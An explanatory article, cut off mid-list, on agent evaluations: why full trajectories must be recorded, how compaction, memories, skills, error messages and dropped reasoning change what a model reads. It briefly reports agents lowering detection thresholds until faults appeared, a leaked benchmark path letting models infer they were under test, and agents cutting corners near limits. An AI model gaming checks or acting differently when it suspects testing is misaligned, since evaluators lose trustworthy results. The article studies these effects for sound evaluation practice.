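# Recording full agent trajectories to recover what a model saw in an evaluation

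## What reaches the model in an agent evaluation

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can run commands, edit files or search the web. In an agent evaluation, researchers give the agent a task, let it work through a series of steps and score the result. At each step, the software assembles a new block of text and sends it to the model. Because this text is assembled during the run, the prompt files in a project's repository (its task descriptions, templates and configuration) contain only part of the model's input. Recording a full trajectory means saving every model input and output, along with the tool results and the final state of the run. Someone can later use this record to establish what the model saw before it acted.

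### The LLaMA-65B scores of 2023

Doubts about what a model received in a test predate agents. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, noticed that LLaMA-65B scored far lower there on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, than in the paper that introduced the model. Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, ran the same model weights through three programs that administer MMLU. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that the model scored 63.7 with HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, 63.6 with the code of the Berkeley team that created MMLU, and 48.8 with the code of the non-profit EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used.

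The prompts differed slightly. Berkeley's prompt opened with a line naming the subject of the questions. EleutherAI's left that line out and put the words "Question:" and "Choices:" before the question and the options. The programs also extracted answers differently. Berkeley's code took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability. HELM's code let the model produce any word and counted the answer as right only if it produced the right letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. The choice of program changed the ranking. LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with Berkeley's code and trailed it by 3.9 with EleutherAI's.

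Users in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* also traced low scores to a fault in how EleutherAI's code turned the question and the candidate answer into tokens, the word pieces that a model processes. One user reported that a later version of the code raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average. Neither page divides the 14.9-point gap among wording, answer extraction and tokenization, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from what the model read. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) adds that neither the Berkeley nor the EleutherAI pipeline published the prompts, outputs and grading inputs that would have let an outsider recompute the score.

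Hugging Face could settle the matter by comparing code, because MMLU evaluation code fixes each prompt's text in advance. But an agent evaluation may send hundreds of requests for one task, and later requests depend on the results of earlier ones.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe the components in terms that most of the field would recognize:

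- The benchmark supplies the tasks and their solutions.
- The model produces text in response to text.
- The scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop.
- The evaluation harness is the infrastructure that hosts the agent's container (an isolated computing environment), keeps track of model calls and handles grading.
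- The grader turns the finished run into a score, for example by running a test suite or by asking another model for a judgment.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" to mean the scaffold, as do many others, but usage varies. The scaffold is also not always separate from the benchmark or the model provider's interface. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, some benchmarks ship with their own scaffold, and some model providers build tool calling into their interfaces. A benchmark score measures the scaffold and the model together. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has scored 45.9% with one scaffold and 55.4% with another on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

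### Who writes the context

The context is everything the model can read in one model call (one request and its response). Several parties write it, including the model, whose earlier replies become part of its input.

| Writer | Contribution to the context | Where an outsider can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark author | Task description, constraints | The benchmark's repository |
| Scaffold developer | System prompt, tool definitions, error messages, reminders | The scaffold's repository, in the version that ran |
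| Model provider | Text around the tool definitions | Partly in the provider's documentation |
| Environment | Command output, file contents, web pages | A record of the run |
| The model | Its earlier replies and tool calls | A record of the run |

The text that the provider adds is easy to overlook. When a request to one of Anthropic's models includes tools, the company's programming interface (API) writes a special system prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools* says this prompt contains a sentence telling the model that it has tools, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's own system prompt and the tool configuration, in that order, but it shows only a placeholder for the formatting instructions. The amount of added text varies by model. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists 675 tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, 290 for Opus 4.8 and 286 for Opus 5.5, so identical requests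 with tools give Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5 different contexts. Token counts do not reveal the exact addition either. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes them as estimates that may include tokens the company adds automatically.

Text from the environment passes through the scaffold, which may change it before the model reads it. For example, Princeton NLP's 2024 documentation for its scaffold SWE-agent describes an option for handling long command output. If a command printed more lines than a set limit, a second model wrote a short summary of the output, and the scaffold sent the agent that summary with a warning that it had replaced the original. Someone who reran the command would see the full output, which the agent never read.

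Even the scaffold's own text can be hard to recover later. Meridian Labs' *Mini SWE Agent* explains how to run a small coding scaffold of that name inside Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework. By default, the integration downloads the scaffold's current stable version. An evaluator who neither fixes the version nor records which one ran may later look up templates that have changed since the run.

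### One model call, step by step

Take a task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs that people reported on the code-hosting site GitHub.

1. The evaluation harness reads the task file, starts a container with the right version of the code and passes the text of the bug report to the scaffold.
2. The scaffold inserts the report into a template, adds its system prompt and its tool definitions, and sends all of this to the provider as a structured request. For Anthropic's API the system prompt and the tool definitions sit in fields of their own, outside the list of messages.
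3. The provider's API converts the request into one continuous sequence of tokens, including any text of its own.
4. The model generates a continuation. The API splits it into parts, such as ordinary text and a tool call with a name and arguments, and returns them to the scaffold.
5. The scaffold checks whether it has received a final answer, a tool call or something malformed. If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool and puts the output into the next request.

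The model keeps no memory between calls, so each request has to contain everything the model needs from earlier ones. Anthropic's documentation gives a minimal example with a weather tool. The first request contains the tool's definition and one message, a question about the weather in San Francisco. The model responds with a call to the tool, and the application looks up the weather, which is 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy. The second request repeats the definition and the question and adds two messages, the model's tool call and the result.

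### The context function

Zhang and colleagues put this arrangement into a formula. They write s_t for the agent's state at step t, which includes the accumulated conversation and any stored memory. The model chooses its next action a_t according to

a_t ~ π_θ( · | c(s_t) )

Here π_θ is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, and c is the context function, the part of the scaffold that builds the model's input. The model receives only c(s_t), not s_t itself. After the action a_t, the environment returns an observation o_t, which the scaffold filters and combines with s_t and a_t to form the next state, s_{t+1}.

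Prompt files contain only parts of c, such as templates and rules for inserting text. The model reads the value of c at each step, which depends on a state that did not exist before the run. Even a developer who knows every line of the scaffold's code cannot compute c(s_20) without knowing what the model did in the earlier steps and what the environment returned. Recording the state is not enough either, because a scaffold may save the complete conversation, which corresponds to s_t, but show the model only the last part of it.

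### Trajectories and the append-only condition

How much an evaluator has to save depends on how the scaffold moves from one context to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define the trajectory of a run as a single joined sequence. Let C_k be the context at step k, G_k the model's output and R_k the response of the environment, for instance a tool result. A run j of K steps has the trajectory

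τ_j = C_1 ⊕ G_1 ⊕ R_1 ⊕ G_2 ⊕ R_2 ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where ⊕ joins two pieces end to end and C_1 holds the system prompt and the task. The formula contains only the first context. The others need no separate place in it as long as the scaffold never does anything except append, because in that case

C_{k+1} = C_k ⊕ G_k ⊕ R_k

and each context consists of everything that precedes that step's output. To find out what the model read at step 7, one cuts the sequence just before G_7. A complete record also needs the final state of the environment, which the formula leaves out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that announces a successful booking at the end of the run, while the actual outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

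Bjarnason and colleagues limit their definition to append-only scaffolds, which include both scaffolds in their study of 60,000 runs. The scaffold that Meridian Labs' integration runs, mini-swe-agent, is also append-only. Its *Nano SWE Agent* is advertised as having a "completely linear history", in which the trajectory and the messages sent to the model are the same.

Many popular coding agents work differently. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents based on their source code, lists Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenCode as scaffolds that use a language model to summarize the conversation. Replacing earlier parts of a conversation with a summary so that the run can continue is called compaction. Another scaffold, Agentless, keeps no conversation history and sends each request as a single self-contained prompt. In such runs, C_{k+1} no longer extends C_k.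 The joined sequence still contains the outputs and tool results in the right order, but cutting it at step k no longer gives the context of step k, so the evaluator has to save each request separately.

Whether a given run was append-only is something a program can check. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, a system that trains agents on recorded model calls, compare each request with an earlier one. If p_i and p_{i+1} are the token sequences of two requests, the later one can continue the earlier one only if

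p_{i+1}[1 : |p_i|] = p_i

which means that the later request must begin with the whole of the earlier one, token for token. Compaction and rewritten prompts break the match, and Polar then begins a new chain of requests. The same happens when the agent starts a sub-agent, a second agent with its own conversation. The equation does not cover the model's response to the earlier request, however. A scaffold that removed the model's reasoning before the next call could pass this check, although the joined sequence would wrongly place that reasoning in the later context.

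Anthropic's guide to evaluations defines the transcript, for its own API, as the full array of messages at the end of a run. That array contains the whole conversation if the scaffold only appends messages, but after compaction it holds only what was kept. The system prompt and tool definitions are sent in separate fields, so an evaluator has to save them too in either case.

### An invented run of three calls

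Suppose the task is to repair a date parser in a Python project. The prompt files contain two messages: the scaffold's system prompt and the task description.

| No. | Message | Writer | First read in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt | Scaffold developer | Call 1 |
| 2 | Task: make the parser accept two-digit years | Benchmark author | Call 1 |
| 3 | Tool call to open dates.py | Model | Call 2 |
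| 4 | The first 200 lines of dates.py and a notice that the scaffold cut the rest | Environment and scaffold | Call 2 |
| 5 | A rule from the project's instruction file: never edit the vendor folder | Project's authors, inserted by the scaffold | Call 2 |
| 6 | An attempted edit in the wrong format | Model | Call 3 |
| 7 | An error message with the correct format | Scaffold developer | Call 3 |

By the third call the model reads seven messages. Someone who has only the two in the prompt files would miss:

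- the model's own earlier replies;
- the part of dates.py that the model saw, and the fact that it did not see the rest;
- the rule about the vendor folder, and the fact that it arrived only after the first call;
- the failed edit and the correction that followed;
- the provider's text around the tool definitions, which is not among the seven messages at all.

The wording of messages 5 and 7 may well be in the project or the scaffold's code, but a reader who found it there still would not know whether or when this run triggered those messages.

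In a variant of this example, the scaffold compacts the conversation before the third call, replacing messages 3 to 5 with one line: "Opened dates.py; the year is handled in line 40." The third request holds five messages and no longer includes the rule about the vendor folder. The model then edits a file in that folder. A log that joins all messages in order has the rule before the edit, so the model seems to have ignored an instruction it could read. The final array of messages lacks the rule, so a grader working from it alone would have no reason to object to the edit. Only the separate requests show that the rule was present in call 2 and missing from call 3. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a proposal for a database of agent runs, describes this kind of failure, in which an agent breaks a constraint because a summary dropped the message that contained it, and investigators have to reconstruct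 the earlier context to find out which compaction removed it.

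## Instructions that enter the context only when triggered

The rule about the vendor folder in the invented run is conditional context, which is text that enters the context only after a trigger. The model can receive different instructions in two runs of the same task with the same prompt files, because a trigger may occur in only one of them.

| Trigger | Text that enters | Usual place in the request | What it looks like to the model |
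|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a session | Instruction files, memories, names and descriptions of skills | System prompt, or a message before the task | Standing instructions, or facts about the user |
| An action by the agent | Body of a skill, rules for a directory, definition of a further tool | Tool result, a message after it, or the field for tool definitions | Material the agent asked for, sometimes with text it did not ask for |
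| A failure | Error message, format correction, prompt to continue | Tool result or a new user message | Feedback on the last step |
| A limit on time, steps or tokens | Warning about what remains, request for a final answer | New user message, or a line added to a tool result | A notice that appears to come from the user or the environment |

The last column matters because a request has only a few roles, such as system, user and tool. When a scaffold sends its own reminder in the user's role, the model may have only the wording to distinguish it from something the user typed.

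### Instruction files, memories and lists of skills

At the start of a session, a coding scaffold searches certain directories and adds what it finds to the context. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how current scaffolds do this. Claude Code reads files named CLAUDE.md, while Codex and OpenCode read AGENTS.md, so a project with only an AGENTS.md file may give Codex instructions that Claude Code never loads. All three scaffolds look for these files in both the project and the user's own configuration. Claude Code also reloads notes that the agent wrote for itself in earlier sessions.

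A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, whose header holds a name and a short description. At the start, the scaffold puts only the names and descriptions of the installed skills into the model's context. The instructions stay on disk until the model loads them.

A single-sentence memory can change the result considerably. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured this with TRACE, a framework for changing one part of a scaffold at a time. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections under ten conditions: a control without memory and nine memories of one or two sentences each. For each question, a search tool returned the same ten articles in every condition. Hagar ran every combination of model, question and condition ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials. Each trial with a memory had a matching trial without one,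 with the same model, question and order of search results.

The scaffold sent the memory as a user-role message just before the question, and a user of the interface would not see this message. Tags marked the text as a memory, but the model had no instructions for using it. One memory stated that the user likes to read a certain publisher. It raised the share of answers that cited this publisher among their first three sources by 33 percentage points for both left-leaning and centrist publishers, and by 39 for right-leaning ones.

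The size of the effect depends partly on how many sources a model cites. Without a memory, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles per answer, so adding the memory mostly moved the preferred publisher up the list. The GPT models cited about three, so the memory often affected whether the publisher appeared at all. GPT-6 Luna cited the right-leaning publisher among its first three sources in 8% of answers without the memory and in 58% with it.

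Other memories had smaller effects. A sentence identifying the user as a Republican shifted the first three citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory about distrust of mainstream media raised citations of an article with false or conspiratorial claims by 6.3 points on average. Most of that increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which went from 24% to 54%, while the OpenAI models never cited such an article. A sentence about a houseplant on the user's desk had no detectable effect, which suggests that the memories' content mattered, not just the presence of an extra message. The experiment covers five questions and one way of delivering a memory, so the figures may not apply to products that place memories elsewhere in the context.

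### Files from the evaluator's own machine

The same search for instruction files can bring in text that nobody meant to test. Suppose an evaluator uses a coding scaffold for daily work and keeps a personal file with an instruction to run all tests before finishing. If the evaluation runs under the same user account, the scaffold finds that file and adds it to the context in every run. A colleague without that file may get a lower score with the same benchmark, model and scaffold version, and neither repository contains the reason. Running the agent's commands in a container does not prevent this if the scaffold runs outside the container and reads its configuration there.

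Hagar built TRACE on Pi, an open-source scaffold that by default looks for project instruction files, installed skills and extensions on the machine where it runs. TRACE turns this search off, so only the resources named in the experiment's configuration should be loaded. It starts each run as a separate process in a new temporary directory and logs which resources each session loaded, so an evaluator can check that nothing else was loaded.

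Earlier runs can also add unplanned text to the context. If an agent can read notes from its first attempt at a task, its second attempt is no longer an independent trial. Dong and colleagues therefore require a new workspace and a new session for every run without memory, and they forbid runs to share history, caches or stored memories. If a scaffold can't turn memory off, they give the run its own empty memory store.

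### Text that the agent's own actions bring in

During a run, the agent's actions partly determine which instructions it reads. When the model loads a skill based on its description, the skill's body enters the context, usually as a tool result. The agent may then open scripts or reference files in the same folder. Some scaffolds add a directory's rules when the agent first works there, as in the vendor folder example. Others start with a few tools and a search function, and add a tool's full definition only after the agent finds it.

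Loading instructions only when triggered can change what a score measures, as in TAU-bench Airline, where an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer and has to follow the airline's policy. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents, published results for two scaffolds on this benchmark. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) points out that the Tool-Calling scaffold puts the policy in the system prompt, while the Generalist scaffold leaves it in a file that the agent must open. An agent that violates the policy with Tool-Calling has failed to apply text that was in its context. With the Generalist scaffold, the agent may never have read the policy, so the score also measures whether it looked for it.

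We don't know how much this difference affects scores. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the Generalist trailed by 13 points in the published results, but Liu found that correcting a grading fault closed the pooled gap. The two scaffolds also allow different numbers of steps, so neither the original gap nor the later tie isolates the effect of where the policy is.

A study of fault detection in sound recordings comes closer to isolating such an effect. Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, gave an agent recordings from the interior of a car, some of them with faults such as dropouts or clipping. They compared four configurations of the scaffold on eight prompts, with ten runs for each combination:

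- no analysis programs;
- 13 analysis programs without documentation;
- the same programs with documentation;
- the programs, the documentation and a file of detection thresholds that the agent could choose to open.

When the agent had to name and locate the faults in one recording, the four configurations scored 0.26, 0.60, 0.69 and 1.00 on a scale that penalizes both missed and invented faults. The documentation made no demonstrable difference to the scores, but it changed the agent's behavior. Agents with documentation used the supplied fault detectors in almost every run, while those without it tended to take basic measurements and judge the result themselves.

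The threshold file made the clearest difference. Without it, agents made up their own thresholds and, if they found no fault, lowered them until faults appeared. When asked whether anything was wrong with a clean recording, the agent with documented programs answered correctly in 2 of 10 runs, while the agent that also had the threshold file answered correctly in all 10. Reading the file was optional, but the agent opened it in every run, so these scores show the effect of text the model actually read.

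Hildenbrand and colleagues then placed a corrupted copy of the threshold table in the agent's memory file, contradicting the correct file. When the instructions mentioned both sources equally, the agent used only the correct table in 25 of 30 runs, only the corrupted one in 4, and both in 1. When the instructions recommended the correct file first, the agent used it alone in all 30. A higher reasoning setting led the agent to consult both tables in 11 of 30 runs but did not improve the scores. The agent had access to the same text under both sets of instructions, and a few words elsewhere in the context determined which part of it the agent used.

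### Error messages and limits

Some text enters the context only when something goes wrong. If a command fails, the model receives the error. If its reply does not fit the required format, the scaffold may return a correction with an example, as in the third call of the invented run. If the model replies without calling a tool, some scaffolds send a message telling it to continue, which can keep an agent going when it would otherwise have stopped or refused. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which covers 6,390 runs on cybersecurity tasks, includes diagrams of the scaffold's message flow because these details affect how one interprets the results.

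Error messages can also reveal that the agent is in a test. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) report in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, exposed the full path of the evaluation, including a directory called "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later. A model that saw such an error had reason to infer that the request was not real, and might have refused or complied on that basis.

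Errors triggered the clue, so it appeared only in runs that had one. Those runs could also test how the model behaves when it suspects an evaluation, in addition to how it treats a harmful request. A model that makes more mistakes with its tools would see the path more often, so the leak could also distort comparisons between models. Dubois and colleagues do not estimate how much it affected the scores.

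Some messages enter the context only when a run nears a limit. A scaffold may add a message saying that five steps remain, or one requesting a final answer when the token budget is nearly exhausted. Only long runs contain these messages, and runs tend to be long when the task is hard or the agent is slow. If an agent starts to cut corners after such a message, the record has to show the message and the step at which it appeared. Otherwise a reader might mistake the change for a habit of the model.

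### What SkillsBench measured

The most systematic measurements of conditional context so far come from studies of skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each combination attempted each task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had selected for the task, for a total of 9,396 runs. The two conditions differed only in whether the folder of skills was available. Both used the same automatic tests and the same task instruction, which never mentioned the skills.

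With skills, the average pass rate rose 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points, but pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of equal length, so some of the gain might come simply from having more text in the context.

Agents do not always read the skills available to them. On average, they read at least one of the task's skills in about 73% of the runs where they could. The share ranged from 46% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the scaffold OpenHands to 99% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. It also varied between scaffolds for the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro read a skill in 90% of runs in Google's own scaffold, Gemini CLI, and in 54% in OpenHands. Its gains were 24.8 points in Gemini CLI and 19.0 points in OpenHands.

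In another part of the study, agents wrote their own skills, and a new session then attempted the task with them. Pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than without any skills. Li and colleagues closely examined 12 of these runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never listed, read or mentioned the new skills. The outcomes of those 10 runs therefore cannot be evidence about the quality of the instructions.

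### The dilution formula

When agents read a skill in only some runs, the average gain understates what the skill does once read. Let r be the share of runs in which the agent reads the skill, p₁ the success rate with the skill in the context and p₀ the success rate without it. If an unread skill has no effect, the pass rate with the skill available is

P = r·p₁ + (1 − r)·p₀

and the measured gain is

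P − p₀ = r·(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose reading a skill raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%, but the agent reads it in only 44% of runs. The pass rate with the skill available is then 0.44 × 60% + 0.56 × 40% = 48.8%. The measured gain is 8.8 points, although reading the skill adds 20. Detecting a gain of 8.8 points takes about five times as many runs as detecting a gain of 20.

*AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test in which Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, packaged the framework's documentation as a skill. The agent never invoked the skill in 56% of cases, so a reading rate of 44% is realistic. Vercel also tried putting an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, which the agent always sees. This version reached a success rate of 100%, against 79% at best for the skill, according to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for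 AI coding agents*. The two versions also differed in form, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from agents failing to open the skill.

The formula still holds when runs differ in their chance of success, if p₁ and p₀ refer only to the kind of run in which the agent reads the skill. It requires that an unread skill change nothing, which is only approximately true because the skill's name and description are in the context from the start and may give the model a hint or distract it.

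### Why readers and non-readers are not comparable

If we skip the formula and compare logged runs in which the agent read the skill with those in which it did not, the result may be misleading. The agent chose whether to read the skill, and its reasons may also affect success. An agent may ignore a skill because it can already do the task, or look for help only after getting stuck. A careful agent may both read the instructions and check its answer, in which case the comparison would attribute the benefit of checking to reading the skill.

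Li and colleagues report figures that show how misleading this comparison can be. They give the pass rate for all runs with skills available and for the runs that read one, and subtraction gives the rate for the runs that read none.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | Kimi K2.6 in OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that read a skill | 68% | 58% | 54% |
| Pass rate, readers | 63.9% | 57.3% | 68.7% |
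| Pass rate, non-readers | 55.4% | 49.5% | 34.1% |
| Difference in the logs | 8.5 points | 7.8 points | 34.6 points |
| Pass rate without skills available | 43.0% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| Gain from making skills available | 18.2 points | 20.6 points | 19.0 points |
| Gain divided by share of readers | 26.7 points | 35.6 points | 35.2 points |

For Claude Opus 4.7, the estimated benefit of reading a skill is 8.5 points based on the logs, but about 27 based on the experiment, corrected for dilution. The estimates probably differ because the agent tended to skip the skills on tasks it could do without them. Its non-reading runs passed 55% of the time, compared with 43% over all tasks when it had no skills. The two estimates differ even more for Kimi K2.6. They nearly agree for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but an evaluator who had only the runs with skills could not have known that.

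### Forced loading

An evaluator can withhold the skill from one group of runs and make the agent load it in every run of the other. The agent's judgment about the task then does not determine which runs include the skill, so a difference in pass rates beyond chance is an effect of loading it.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three runs per task in each condition. In one condition, the agent chose whether to load the available skills. In another, it was explicitly instructed to load them all.

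| Model and scaffold | No skills | Agent's choice | Forced loading | Runs that loaded any skill by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 35.4% | 51.2% | 55.4% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Qwen-Code | 20.5% | 31.6% | 41.2% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.5, Terminus-2 | 21.8% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 86% |

Forcing Qwen to load skills nearly doubled its gain, from 11.1 to 20.7 points. It made no difference for Kimi, which already loaded skills in most runs. Claude's gains with forced loading and with a choice differed by 4.2 points, which could be chance, since each figure comes from only 252 runs.

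The simple formula mispredicts the gains for both Claude and Qwen. With a forced gain of 20.0 points and a loading rate of 62%, it predicts a gain of 12.4 points when Claude chooses for itself, but the observed gain was 15.8. Claude may have loaded the skills mainly on tasks where they helped most, or the descriptions may have helped on their own. For Qwen, the formula predicts 15.3 points, which is too high. The loading rate also counts any run that loaded at least one skill, even if the task came with three. Claude loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of runs.

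This difference in counting helps explain why the two studies disagree. Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck, because most runs read at least one, while Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to select the right ones. Liu and colleagues' other tests support their conclusion for large collections. When they mixed the curated skills with irrelevant ones, Claude's pass rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%. When Claude had to search a collection of about 34,000 skills that included the curated ones, its pass rate was 40.1%, and it loaded at least one skill in only 44% of runs. Without the curated skills in the collection, its pass rate was 38.4%, and it loaded a skill in 16% of runs.

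In that last condition, the gain over no skills was 3.0 points. Dividing it by the reading rate of 0.16 suggests that the skills were worth about 18 points when read, but the division also magnifies the random error. With 252 runs per condition, treated as independent, the standard error of the gain is about 4 points, which becomes about 26 after the division. When the reading rate is low, only forced loading can give a usable estimate of the text's effect.

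Forced loading measures the value of a skill's text when every run reads it, including runs in which the agent would have had good reason to ignore it. The order to load the skill is also an additional instruction. Someone deciding whether to install a skill needs to know the gain when the agent chooses whether to load it, while someone deciding whether to rewrite the skill or its description needs both that figure and the gain under forced loading. Graders must similarly decide how to treat rules that never entered the context. The benchmark OctoBench handles these separately from rules that did.

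Dong and colleagues plan to compare agents that have no skills, agents given skills that a person selected for the task, and agents that must choose from a whole installed library. They will test each condition with memory on and off, across four scaffolds and 11 models. Each combination will run three times on each of four research tasks from materials science and biology, for a total of 3,168 runs. For each run, they will record which skills the scaffold offered, which it loaded and which the agent invoked, so that they can tell whether an agent failed to find a skill or found it but didn't benefit. They have published the design but no results.

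They describe the gain from selected skills as the limit of what skills can contribute. But the design doesn't force the agent to load any skill, so the agent may leave even a selected one unread. The Qwen result suggests that the true limit can be considerably higher.

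## Context lost before it reaches the model

An agent may choose not to open a skill, which keeps the skill's text out of the context, but text can also go missing for reasons the agent doesn't control. The scaffold or the provider's interface may remove it between two calls, or the evaluator may have left out something the task assumes. The table shows four such losses in the invented run, in which an agent repairs a date parser.

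| Loss | Request without the loss | Request with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning | The model's reasoning ("line 40 reads the year, but line 112 checks it again"), then its call to open dates.py | Only the call to open dates.py |
| Old tool result | The call to open dates.py, then 200 lines of code | The call, then a notice that the scaffold cleared the result, or neither message |
| Detail lost in compaction | All earlier messages, including the rule about the vendor folder | A summary that omits the rule |
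| Missing tool or file | The command that runs the tests, then "1 failed, 11 passed" | The same command, then "command not found" |

An error message or a notice that a result was cleared shows the model that something is missing, but a request without the earlier reasoning or a summary that omits a rule looks complete.

### Earlier reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the next request does not always include it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, gives a formula for this loss. An append-only scaffold would add the model's whole output to the conversation history H_t, followed by the tool's output o_t. If the scaffold leaves the reasoning out, only the action a_t remains of the model's output:

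H_{t+1} = H_t ⊕ assistant(a_t) ⊕ tool(o_t)

The model can then still read what it did, but not why. MiniMax (2025), in *Interleaved Thinking Unlocks Reliable MiniMax-M2 Agentic Capability*, published scores with and without the earlier reasoning a week after releasing its model M2:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | Customer service with a simulated user | 87 | 64 |
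| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | Questions that require search and other tools | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | Search and professional tasks | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 |

MiniMax blames the interface for the lost reasoning. Many applications call models through OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which had no way to pass reasoning back in the next request. A scaffold built on that format dropped the reasoning even if its developer had never considered whether to keep it. Anthropic's format could carry the reasoning, but many applications left it out anyway. MiniMax addressed this by returning the reasoning in a separate field, which the application includes in its next request.

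MiniMax ran these tests on its own model and used the results to recommend its own API. The post doesn't give the number of runs or margins of error. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the difference there is 11 tasks and could be chance. The later technical report describes a similar test without scores. It mentions particularly large gains in software engineering, where the gain in 2025 was smallest. The report also covers later models in the series, so it may refer to different tests.

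OpenAI has reported an effect in the same direction. GPT-5's score on the retail tasks of Tau-bench, the predecessor of Tau², rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when the application switched interfaces and passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, according to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*.

In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, outside researchers Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of deleting a model's earlier reasoning depends heavily on the model. They tested eight models on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a user makes two to eight requests in a row. In one condition, the model could read all its earlier reasoning. In another, the researchers deleted the reasoning from every turn before the current one but kept all tool calls and results. They ran each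 condition three times.

| Model | Tasks | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 200 | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 200 | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 200 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 794 | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 794 | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 794 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 794 | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 794 | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Baichuan-M2 (unrelated to MiniMax's M2) almost stopped working without its reasoning. In one task, it made four calls and reached the correct result when it had its reasoning, but stopped responding after one call when it did not. Size does not explain this, since the other two 32-billion-parameter models hardly changed.

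A model's behavior can change even when its score does not. In one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 calls with its earlier reasoning and 410 without it, and succeeded both times. R1-Distill-14B scored slightly higher without its reasoning, but deleting only the reasoning from the first 40% of turns raised the share of sessions in which it repeated an identical call from 17% to 66%. In one of those sessions, it listed the same directory 418 times.

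*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B by about 3–5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, while Li, Jia and colleagues found no detectable effect for that model. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) suggests why some models lose so little when earlier reasoning is dropped. In its tests of how agents track a changing state, writing new reasoning at each step mattered more than keeping the old. Keeping old reasoning made little difference while the model was still writing new reasoning, though it helped more in longer episodes. A model that can work out its plan again from the tool calls and results may need only extra time to make up for the missing reasoning.

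### A bug that began after an idle hour

Lost reasoning can also depend on a trigger, as it did in Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, explains how this happened:

1. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic also caches recent requests, which makes the next request in a session cheaper and faster.
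2. After a long pause, the cached text is gone and the API has to process the whole conversation again. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to save tokens in this situation. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would clear the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history.
3. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Each request instructed the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning.
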